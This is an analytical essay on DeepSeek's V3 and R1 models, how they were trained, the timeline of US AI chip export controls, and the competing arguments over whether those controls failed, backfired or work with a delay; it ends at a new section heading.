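# What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 Models Showed About US Chip Export Controls

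## The two models and the chip rules in force when they were built

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that used machine learning to choose its trades. The fund, rather than outside investors, paid for the research. DeepSeek released a large language model called V3 in late December 2024 and R1, a model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both performed nearly as well as leading American models of the time, and anyone could download them.

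Since October 2022 the United States had required a licence for sales of the best AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had weakened to comply with those rules. Politicians, investors and analysts immediately drew contradictory conclusions about whether such export controls work. Judging those conclusions requires some knowledge of how such models are developed and what US law prohibited at the time.

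### V3 and R1

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, developers feed the model text, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The resulting model, V3-Base, can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. DeepSeek then trained it briefly on examples and rewards to produce V3, the chat model. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

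R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built it from V3-Base. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned only by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), with no worked solutions to copy. In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program then checked the answers by comparing final maths results with known solutions or by running code against test cases.

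The next step was to compare the 16 answers to a question with one another. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns one point. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the high-scoring answers and less likely to produce the low-scoring ones. The older standard method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within the group removes the need for that network, which saves memory and computation.

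Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being taught to. But its answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. For R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), written at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describes R1's reported scores as level with those of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on many reasoning and maths tests.

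R1's dependence on V3 matters for the argument about chips. Guo and colleagues themselves say that the pretrained model already has the potential for complex reasoning, and that reinforcement learning unlocks it. Mercer and colleagues add that, according to some researchers, similar methods had given far worse results two years earlier, presumably because the base models were weaker. If so, R1's reasoning ability also depended on the hardware used to train V3.

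### Why training takes thousands of linked chips

Engineers measure training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) working for one hour. Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. The $5.6 million cost reported in headlines assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excludes all earlier research. Pretraining would have taken a single chip about 300 years, but DeepSeek ran 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips at once and finished it in less than two months.

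A single H800 chip could not have trained V3 in any amount of time, because the model does not fit in its memory. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore spread the model over many chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. The speed of this exchange is called interconnect bandwidth. Each server in DeepSeek's cluster held eight chips, joined by a fast Nvidia link called NVLink. Data travelled between servers over InfiniBand, a network less than a third as fast as NVLink. When the links are slow, chips sit idle waiting for data. A limit on link speed can therefore hamper large training runs even if it does not limit the chip's computing speed.

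V3's design reduces computation but requires more data to move between chips. It is a mixture of experts, so much of the network consists of small sub-networks called "experts". A router picks eight of them to process each token, while a few shared parts of the network process every token. Only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active at a time, so V3 needs far less computation than a conventional model of its size. But a token's experts may be on chips in other servers, and the data has to travel there and back. According to DeepSeek, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, but its engineers found ways to do both at once.

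Mercer and colleagues conclude that V3's architecture built on earlier work. They trace the design to a 2020 Google translation system and to Mixtral, a language model in use by January 2024. DeepSeek published its own version of the idea that same month.

### The rules from 2022 to January 2025

The US government imposed its first restriction on AI chips privately. On 26 August 2022, it told Nvidia that the company now needed a licence to export its A100 chip, or the "forthcoming" H100, to China. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Because the H100 had not yet been released, it was never on sale in China without a licence.

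A general rule followed on 7 October 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) announced licence requirements for advanced chips, the machines that make them, and items destined for Chinese supercomputers. The part on AI chips took effect on 21 October.

That rule applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, as South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* explains. Nvidia kept the computing power but slowed the links to make the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. Fortune (2023) reported that their data transfer rate was below the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes a second, so they needed no licence. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using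 the H800 when news of it came out in March 2023.

The H800 could be sold legally for about seven months after that. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on computing performance or a new limit on performance density (performance relative to chip size). The rule also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

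Officials had set 16 November as the starting date, but on 23 October they told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100 and H800 (TechNode, *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China*, 2023). Nvidia had been pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023). Four months later, the company's finance chief said that the US government had not granted it a licence to ship restricted chips to China (Fortune, 2024).

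Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which computes far more slowly than the H800 but has fast links and fast memory. Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) calls it "watered-down". The H20 was still legal when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. According to Nvidia (2025), the government first required a licence for it on 9 April 2025.

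| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | What ended or prevented sales |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | From its launch in 2020 to 26 August 2022 | Government notice to Nvidia, then the October 2022 rule |
| H100 | Never | The August 2022 notice, which came before the chip's launch |
| H800 | From about March 2023 to 23 October 2023 | The October 2023 rule |
| H20 | From 2024 to 9 April 2025 | A new licence requirement, after R1's release |

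The US issued two more packages of export controls within weeks of the models' release. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on high-bandwidth memory in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). This memory is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and AI chips need it for both training and running models. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, lists this change first among eight. The package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. It mainly targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips, and it came too late to affect V3, which DeepSeek released that month.

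The AI Diffusion rule followed on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. It extended chip licensing to a broad range of other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Close allies were exempt, many other countries got quotas, and licence applications for China still faced a presumption of refusal. One purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

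The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. V3's pretraining took roughly 3.3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth of that threshold, on the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but by then the government had announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

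V3's pretraining took less than two months and the model came out in late December 2024, so the run probably took place in the second half of that year. By then, sales of the H800 to China had been illegal for about a year. The chips most likely entered China in 2023, while sales were still legal. The ban applied only to new exports, so anyone in China could keep using chips that were already there.

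Even if the chips were bought legally, using them in one large cluster could have breached a separate restriction on supercomputers. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the cluster behind V3 was "likely in breach" of that restriction, according to a Reuters report carried in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The institute was making a case for restricting the H20 at the time, and its view is an outside legal judgement, not a regulator's finding.

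### What the controls were meant to achieve

Officials gave several aims for the rules, and their emphasis changed over time. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security spoke mostly of the Chinese military. Its head, Alan Estevez, wanted to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's armed forces and its intelligence and security services. At a briefing six days later, the bureau tied the rules to a broader aim, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted. It cited Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

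In October 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo again stressed military uses and promised to limit unintended effects on trade. The December 2024 announcement was more direct about AI. It listed two main objectives: "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" that could change warfare, and holding back a Chinese chip industry independent of foreign suppliers. In January 2025 Sullivan described the Diffusion rule as a way to keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries.

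DeepSeek's success counts differently against each of these aims. Two commercial models are little evidence of what the Chinese military can buy. If the aim was a large lead, the relevant measure is the time between an American model and its Chinese equal. If the aim was to slow China down, DeepSeek's models would have to be compared with what it would have built with unrestricted access to chips, which nobody can observe. The official statements included no promise that Chinese companies would be unable to build good models, though many people who reacted in January 2025 judged the controls by that standard.

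Some commentators concluded that the controls were futile or even self-defeating, because the chip shortage had pushed Chinese engineers to find ways around it. Others answered that the controls work, but with a delay, since V3 ran on chips from before the 2023 ban and the shortage would affect later models. Still others blamed how the rules were written and enforced, pointing out that the US government had allowed sales of the H800 for months and then allowed sales of the H20.

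## The view that DeepSeek proved the controls futile or self-defeating

On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The paper argued that the chip rules, which US officials designed to slow China's progress in AI, "may actually be accelerating it". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter when he met reporters in Taipei that May, and Tom's Hardware used his verdict as the title of its transcript, *Export control was a failure* (2025).

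The same people often call the controls both futile and self-defeating, but these are different claims. The controls were futile if Chinese companies would have built much the same models without them. They were self-defeating if, because of them, Chinese companies have built better models or will end up with better chips.

### Close to the frontier in spite of the rules

The argument that the controls were futile starts with how good V3 and R1 were. According to The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment*, American companies had a comfortable lead until the two models appeared to close the gap. This happened even though US policy aimed for the largest possible lead. Huang told the reporters in Taipei that the restrictions had cost Nvidia a great deal of revenue "and nothing changed". He said Chinese researchers kept working and used the second-best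 chips when they could not get enough of Nvidia's. Brookings added that, before DeepSeek became famous, there was already a black market in restricted chips, and companies could also get around the controls by renting computing power abroad.

But the controls officially aimed to maintain a US lead and slow China's progress, and good Chinese models do not by themselves show that they failed at either. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the model cannot show what happens when such chips are unavailable. Within days of R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he doubted anyone had designed the rules to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that it is easy enough to hide a billion dollars of trade, but not a hundred billion.

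Some critics concede part of this. The Diplomat accepts that losing the A100 and H100 created real bottlenecks, and notes that DeepSeek's founder has said so himself. In December 2025, Huang said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the best American models were "six months ahead" (CSIS, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). Whether a six-month lead means the controls failed depends on how long the lead would have been without them, which Huang did not estimate.

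### Whether the shortage made DeepSeek efficient

If scarcity led to efficiency, the controls did harm even where they worked as intended. A Brookings article argues that a company with enormous computing power can improve its models by using more of it, so it has little pressure to be efficient, while a company without that option has to find ways to use less. The article concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that once China can also make its own leading chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. This argument is conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. The article discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and states that no donation influenced the findings. It is unclear which conclusion would benefit those companies, since they compete with Chinese model builders and also sell computing services around the world.

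Ben Thompson presented the technical evidence in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, on 27 January. Each H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of them to manage traffic between chips. Nvidia's usual programming system, CUDA, does not allow this, so they wrote in a lower-level language called PTX. Thompson thinks nobody would go to this trouble on an H100. He says American laboratories had spent little time on optimisation because Nvidia kept selling them better machines, and that DeepSeek would probably have used a bigger cluster and skipped much of the work if it had had H100s.

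The argument is persuasive up to this point, but it fails when Thompson extends it to every decision in the design of V3. The H800's handicap was its slow links to other chips. Thompson describes it as a lack of "memory bandwidth", the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, which Nvidia had not reduced. This mistake makes one of V3's best-known techniques, which saves memory, look like a response to the export rules.

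DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. As the model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers for every token so far, a key and a value, to avoid recalculating them. This cache takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation, so DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version. The saving comes mainly when the model is answering users, because one chip can then handle more or longer conversations. A company with a hundred thousand H100s would want this as much as DeepSeek does, because it pays to run every conversation.

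Mixture of experts also cuts the cost of serving. Google had used the design with no shortage of chips, and according to Stratechery, observers believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 used it too, with 16 experts of about 110 billion parameters each. A general shortage of chips would be a reason to choose the design, but so would an ordinary budget. The extra traffic between chips makes it an awkward choice on an H800, which can explain some of the extra work DeepSeek did to make it run well.

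V3 is also efficient in ways that have little to do with the links between chips. It does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process than longer ones, and in training it predicts several tokens ahead, so it learns more from each step.

| Technique | What it saves | Does it answer the H800's slow links? |
|---|---|---|
| Processing units reserved for traffic between chips | Time that chips spend waiting for data | Yes |
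| Better balancing of work among experts | Waiting time and traffic | Partly; faster clusters gain too |
| Mixture of experts | Computation, in training and in serving | No; it adds traffic |
| Compressed attention cache | Memory, mostly in serving | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Computation and memory | Slightly, where it shrinks the data sent; the H100 has it too |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | Training steps | No |
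| R1's comparison of answers within a group | A second large network | No |

Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of any of this. He names the attention cache and the mixture of experts as V3's most innovative parts, and credits them to very talented engineers who were "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies". His comparison of resources rests on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800), perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American company had. Amodei says the report may not be true. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the same total, and V3's final training run used only 2,048 chips. The policy newsletter ChinaTalk adds that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, but that may be because DeepSeek's engineers had already worked around the H800's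 slow links.

Amodei also argues that V3's low cost needs no special explanation. He guesses that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Comparable American models were about a year older, and he judges V3 to be behind them by a factor of two in effective computing power, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a little over five times less, which is a smaller drop than he would expect. But his team's 2020 estimate, which counted only better algorithms, was a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, the expected drop is only about 3.4 times, and V3 looks unusually cheap. Amodei also has a stake in the argument, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had argued for tighter controls before R1 appeared.

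Better evidence could settle most of this. DeepSeek's internal records would show which designs it tried, when, and how many chips it had at the time. An outside laboratory could train small versions of V3 on H100s with and without each technique, and any technique that still improved efficiency enough to justify using it would be worth having without a shortage. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent offer a rougher comparison. They bought H800s under the same rules, so if scarcity were enough to produce the savings, they should have found similar ones at about the same time. The most useful figures would be the American laboratories' own efficiency gains, which they keep secret. Amodei, for example, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make his case but would not give its exact cost.

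American companies were already applying DeepSeek's methods by March 2025, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). They could because DeepSeek had published nearly all of them. Their use of the methods suggests that these are valuable even to companies with plenty of chips, although it doesn't show whether those companies would have found them as soon on their own. It also weakens the idea that the controls gave China an advantage, since American companies can now make the same savings and still have the chips that China lacks.

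The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the claim. The H800's slow links very probably caused the work on communication between chips, but there is little sign that they caused the rest. Even the broad version would not show that the controls sped up China's progress, because the savings would also have to be worth more than the computing power China lost. Thompson himself writes that DeepSeek would have been "even more effective with more computing", and he considers the United States justified in withholding the chips.

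### Chinese chips and American influence

Huang's main argument is about who supplies the hardware. He told the reporters in Taipei that half the world's AI researchers are in China and that he wants them to build on Nvidia, as DeepSeek did. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% when President Biden took office to 50%. Chinese suppliers had taken the rest, he said, and the controls had given them "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. By October Nvidia's share was zero, as Ma reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

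Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Huang valued the Chinese market at perhaps $50 billion for the following year. A month before his remarks in Taipei, the company had announced a $5.5 billion write-down after the government began requiring licences for the H20 (Dyos (2025), *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). China Daily reported his verdict on the same day as the Taipei remarks (Ma (2025), *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief*), and in July he told China Central Television that Chinese AI would advance even without Nvidia, according to a transcript from Geopolitechs (2025). Beijing wants the controls lifted, so Chinese state media quoting Huang is not independent support for the claim.

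The Diplomat makes a version of the argument that does not depend on Nvidia's sales. DeepSeek's models need so little computing power that they can run on modest hardware, which creates a market for Chinese chips that could not compete with the best. Within two months, Chinese internet services, carmakers, schools and government offices had begun using the models. If the country that spreads AI most widely gains more than the country with the best model, then the controls pushed China to compete where it is better placed to win. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to show that the controls caused the models to spread, because DeepSeek gave them away and that alone would have spread them quickly.

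By December 2025 Huang was comparing AI chips to 5G mobile networks. Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, had built up scale in 5G at home and then exported, and he expected it to do the same with AI chips. He said China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%. At those rates an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years, though few industries double for that long. Huang was also saying that American chips were "generations ahead". He acknowledged that both the Chinese and American governments had barred Nvidia from the Chinese market, so US policy does not fully explain Nvidia's fall to zero there.

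Huang claimed that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China if allowed to compete, because its chips were better, and also that China would manage just as well without them. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how both could be true. Huang replied that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei's sales grew, but if Nvidia's chips are better, selling them still gives Chinese laboratories more capability. Huang attributed the advantage to easier programming and more available software. When Patel asked whether extra computing power for China was a potential downside, Huang answered by describing the downside of losing the market.

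Patel also doubted that sales would create lasting dependence. He pointed out that Chinese rivals rose even though Tesla and Apple sold well in China, and that American laboratories already run their models on several makers' chips. Huang answered that it is much harder to switch computing platforms than cars, and said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek's later work with Huawei is the best test of that fear. Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, found Huang's answers on China unconvincing.

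### What Huang conceded in 2026

Huang has changed his position on smuggling. For years he said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). On 1 December 2026 he spent nearly 12 hours before House investigators and mostly said that he did not know or could not recall. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

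Huang now accepts that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026), but he still argues against broad restrictions. He says they could give Huawei a protected market, and that licensed sales preserve American influence (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). The admission about smuggling complicates his 2025 verdict. It supports Brookings' early complaint that chips were getting past the rules. But it also means that some Chinese companies had more Nvidia chips than the rules allowed, so their progress is poor evidence of what China can do without those chips.

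## The view that DeepSeek proved the controls bite, with a delay

Dario Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek on 29 January 2025, the same day as the Brookings paper, and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Amodei heads Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he stands to gain if DeepSeek is short of chips.

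Lennart Heim, who studies computing power at the think tank RAND, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years in policy work, defended the controls that same month. Their case depends more on timing. A ban on new sales leaves buyers with the chips they already own, so its effects take years to appear.

### Amodei's argument from scale

Amodei says that when a new method halves the cost of a given level of quality, companies spend the same amount or more to get a better model. He regards V3's low cost as in line with the usual decline in costs. American laboratories would therefore use DeepSeek's methods in training runs that still cost billions of dollars.

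He expects this spending to lead to AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have that many chips, but it is unclear whether China would.

China could make the chips itself or get them from abroad. Amodei thinks Huawei's Ascend chips are too weak, and probably too few, to compete soon. He told ChinaTalk shortly afterwards that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant" because he expects the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

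The remaining route is smuggling, which Amodei thinks is harder at large scale than at small scale. He puts the cost of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion and five million $100 billion. He thinks that even $10 billion of trade is hard to hide and that a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle.

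He concludes that only well-enforced controls can keep millions of chips out of China, so enforcement will largely decide whether China has such systems too or only the United States and its allies do. If both sides have them, he fears that China could pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If only the United States and its allies do, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. He also told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, American developers could perhaps spend six months of it making their systems safe.

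The step about smuggling is weaker than it looks, because a large deal may succeed even if it can't be hidden forever. Heim wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Huawei had already used a proxy company to get about three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. He estimated that they gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. The trade was discovered after a research firm took apart one of Huawei's chips, but by then Huawei had the dies.

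The possibility of theft also weakens the argument. Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from the end of 2024, that a trained model is just a file, so anyone who steals it can skip the training. The thief would still need chips to run it. So even if Amodei is right about everything else, enforcement may determine how much China can use such a system rather than whether it has one.

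### Why a ban on new sales works slowly

Heim and Sihao Huang, writing a week after R1's release, dated the first real restrictions to October 2023, when the United States banned the H800. Chinese companies were still running data centres full of chips from before the ban. The controls would be tested when those companies had to replace the chips or expand the data centres.

Suppose two companies each own 20,000 chips on the day a ban starts. Nothing changes that day. Then one doubles its number of chips and moves to a new generation that is three times as fast, a typical improvement according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). It now has six times the computing power of the other, which has kept its old chips. After another such round, it has 36 times as much. The real gap would grow more slowly because Chinese companies could still buy H20s, rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips.

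A chip shortage may affect a company's best-known model last. Heim and Huang say AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their computing power to run models, so a company short of chips can cut back there and still complete one large training run. But it then serves fewer users and earns less money for its next cluster. It also has less computing power to make synthetic data, the model-written text that developers use to train later models.

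The chip shortage also limits experiments. Developers try many designs before the final training run, and most fail. Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek found its efficient methods through such experiments, on a cluster of 10,000 A100s it owned before the ban. If so, the shortage would make further efficiency gains harder to find, contrary to the claim that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient.

Brundage accepts more of the critics' case than Amodei does. He told ChinaTalk that the controls probably pushed DeepSeek to find some techniques sooner. But he asked why, if having fewer chips were an advantage, the US wouldn't take them away from American companies too. With more chips, a company can have a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or run groups of models that correct one another. Even if China had a model as good as any American one, it would still want chips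 to run many copies at once. He said the controls may be imperfect, but that doesn't make them counterproductive.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Fortune (2025) that the controls had already alerted China to the importance of chips and encouraged suppliers to avoid American parts. She argued that the United States could not undo these effects, so the government should concentrate on making the controls work.

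Some evidence from China doesn't fit the picture of a shortage. In ChinaTalk's interview with Heim, the historian Chris Miller said that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. He added that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not raised their investment in AI as American companies had, possibly because they doubted the demand or feared their own government. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, partly because state-owned companies run their data centres badly. Yet DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API after R1 came out, presumably for lack of chips. The idle chips may be little help to DeepSeek, but they suggest that the controls are only one cause of China's difficulties.

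### The predictions of early 2025

Amodei made two testable predictions. One is in a footnote, where he expected the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the major American companies "to grow greatly on the next generation of clusters" because of the controls.

Amodei also predicted that fewer companies would be able to build good reasoning models. In January 2025 companies were still spending little on the reinforcement learning used to train them. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to build a good one. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point". Companies were already working to raise spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, which he thought few could match. He said the change would come "rapidly" but gave no date.

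Brundage made a similar forecast about DeepSeek itself. By his count, R1 came about two months after OpenAI's o1. He doubted that DeepSeek could then reach the level of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, as fast as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had far more chips.

By spring, Heim's forecast differed from Amodei's. Heim wrote for RAND that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025, but that this would matter less than total computing power, of which the United States had roughly ten times as much as China. Amodei's account implied that the number of companies able to build good reasoning models would soon start to shrink.

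Supporters of the controls also disagree about how many chips a training run has to require before the shortage shows. Heim and Huang put the figure at 100,000. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, argues that China can already build a cluster of that size by concentrating its chips in one laboratory, even though he expected the United States to have three times as many AI chips in total by the end of 2025. He thinks China might even keep up at 300,000 to 500,000 chips. He argues that the controls will become decisive only when training a single model takes millions of chips, which he expects by 2030.

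| Prediction | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead in computing power grows with the next clusters | Amodei | A Chinese company builds a next-generation cluster at least half as large as the biggest American ones |
| Many companies can build good reasoning models only for a short time | Amodei | Several Chinese companies still match the best American models once reinforcement learning costs hundreds of millions of dollars |
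| DeepSeek cannot quickly follow OpenAI from o1 to o3 | Brundage, in ChinaTalk | DeepSeek matches o3 about two months after its release |
| Chinese developers fall behind if training takes 100,000 chips | Heim and Huang | A Chinese model trained on far fewer chips matches American models that needed that many |
| Chinese models catch up in 2025, but China's total computing power does not | Heim, for RAND | Chinese models stay well behind, or China's total comes close to the American one |

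### Whether any result could count against the view

Critics can object that supporters of this view would have claimed victory whatever DeepSeek did. They attributed its strong model to the chips it already had, and would have credited the controls if the model had been weak. When DeepSeek's founder complains about the chip ban, they take it as proof that the ban hurts, and when smuggled chips are found, they call for stricter enforcement. Amodei took DeepSeek's reported mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting", since he argued that without them DeepSeek would probably have owned only H100s.

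Supporters of this view can also explain away a bad result in several ways. Nobody fixed the length of the delay, so they can respond to any good Chinese model by saying that the controls have not yet taken full effect. Amodei's claim covers only well-enforced controls, so they can blame any failure on enforcement. And if Chinese models do catch up, they can switch the measure of success from model quality to total computing power, as Heim's article that spring seemed to do. A Chinese commentary, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, accused Amodei of arguing for a "self-contradicting conclusion", partly because he said that the controls were working and also that DeepSeek probably had smuggled chips. That charge goes too far, since a leaky ban can still reduce supply. But Harithas, who supports the controls, also complains that they have no agreed measure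 of success, so analysts alternate between praising and condemning them.

The best reply to the charge that V3 refuted the controls is that it came too early to test them. If a government banned sales of new petrol cars, the number on the road a year later would be little evidence of whether the ban would work. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise says that the controls may not have had time to take full effect. If so, V3 is not evidence that the controls work either.

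Heim had already described the delay before R1's release, so he did not invent it to explain the model away. In the interview from the end of 2024, he said that nobody should expect the controls to have an immediate effect on systems trained with around 20,000 chips. He also said the controls would become ineffective if computing power stopped being the main factor in what a model can do. The change of measure has a similar defence, because Heim and Huang had already written in January that controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run.

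The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Supporters of this view claim both that computing power decides who can build the best models and that controls can keep enough of it from China. If a Chinese company matched the best American models using a tenth of the computing power, that would be evidence against the first claim. If it matched them using a million smuggled chips, the first claim could still be true, but the second would be false. Supporters cannot count such a case as a success for the controls, since the US government has to enforce them despite smuggling. Heim and Huang mention credible reports of large-scale smuggling, so it matters which chips a Chinese company used.

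The economist Barry Eichengreen (2025) proposed a broader test, under which the controls would have proved ineffective or even counterproductive if China closed the technology gap faster than it would have without them. That is the right comparison, but nobody can make it directly.

Some of Amodei's opponents also expect a delay, so a lag of a few months would not settle the argument either. A Chinese engineer, whose rebuttal appeared in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, agreed that the controls might delay some breakthroughs but denied that they could shut China out in the long run. Amodei's argument depends on the gap widening during the years he thinks are decisive.

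The first results were mixed. A July 2025 article in AI Frontiers concluded that limits on hardware had "not really" held back Chinese models, though it allowed that a gap might open over the next year or two. The hardware forecast has more support. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. But he compared single chips from two makers. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought, rented or smuggled, so the ratio overstates the gap between their clusters and American ones of the same size.

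## The view that DeepSeek exposed badly drawn and badly enforced rules

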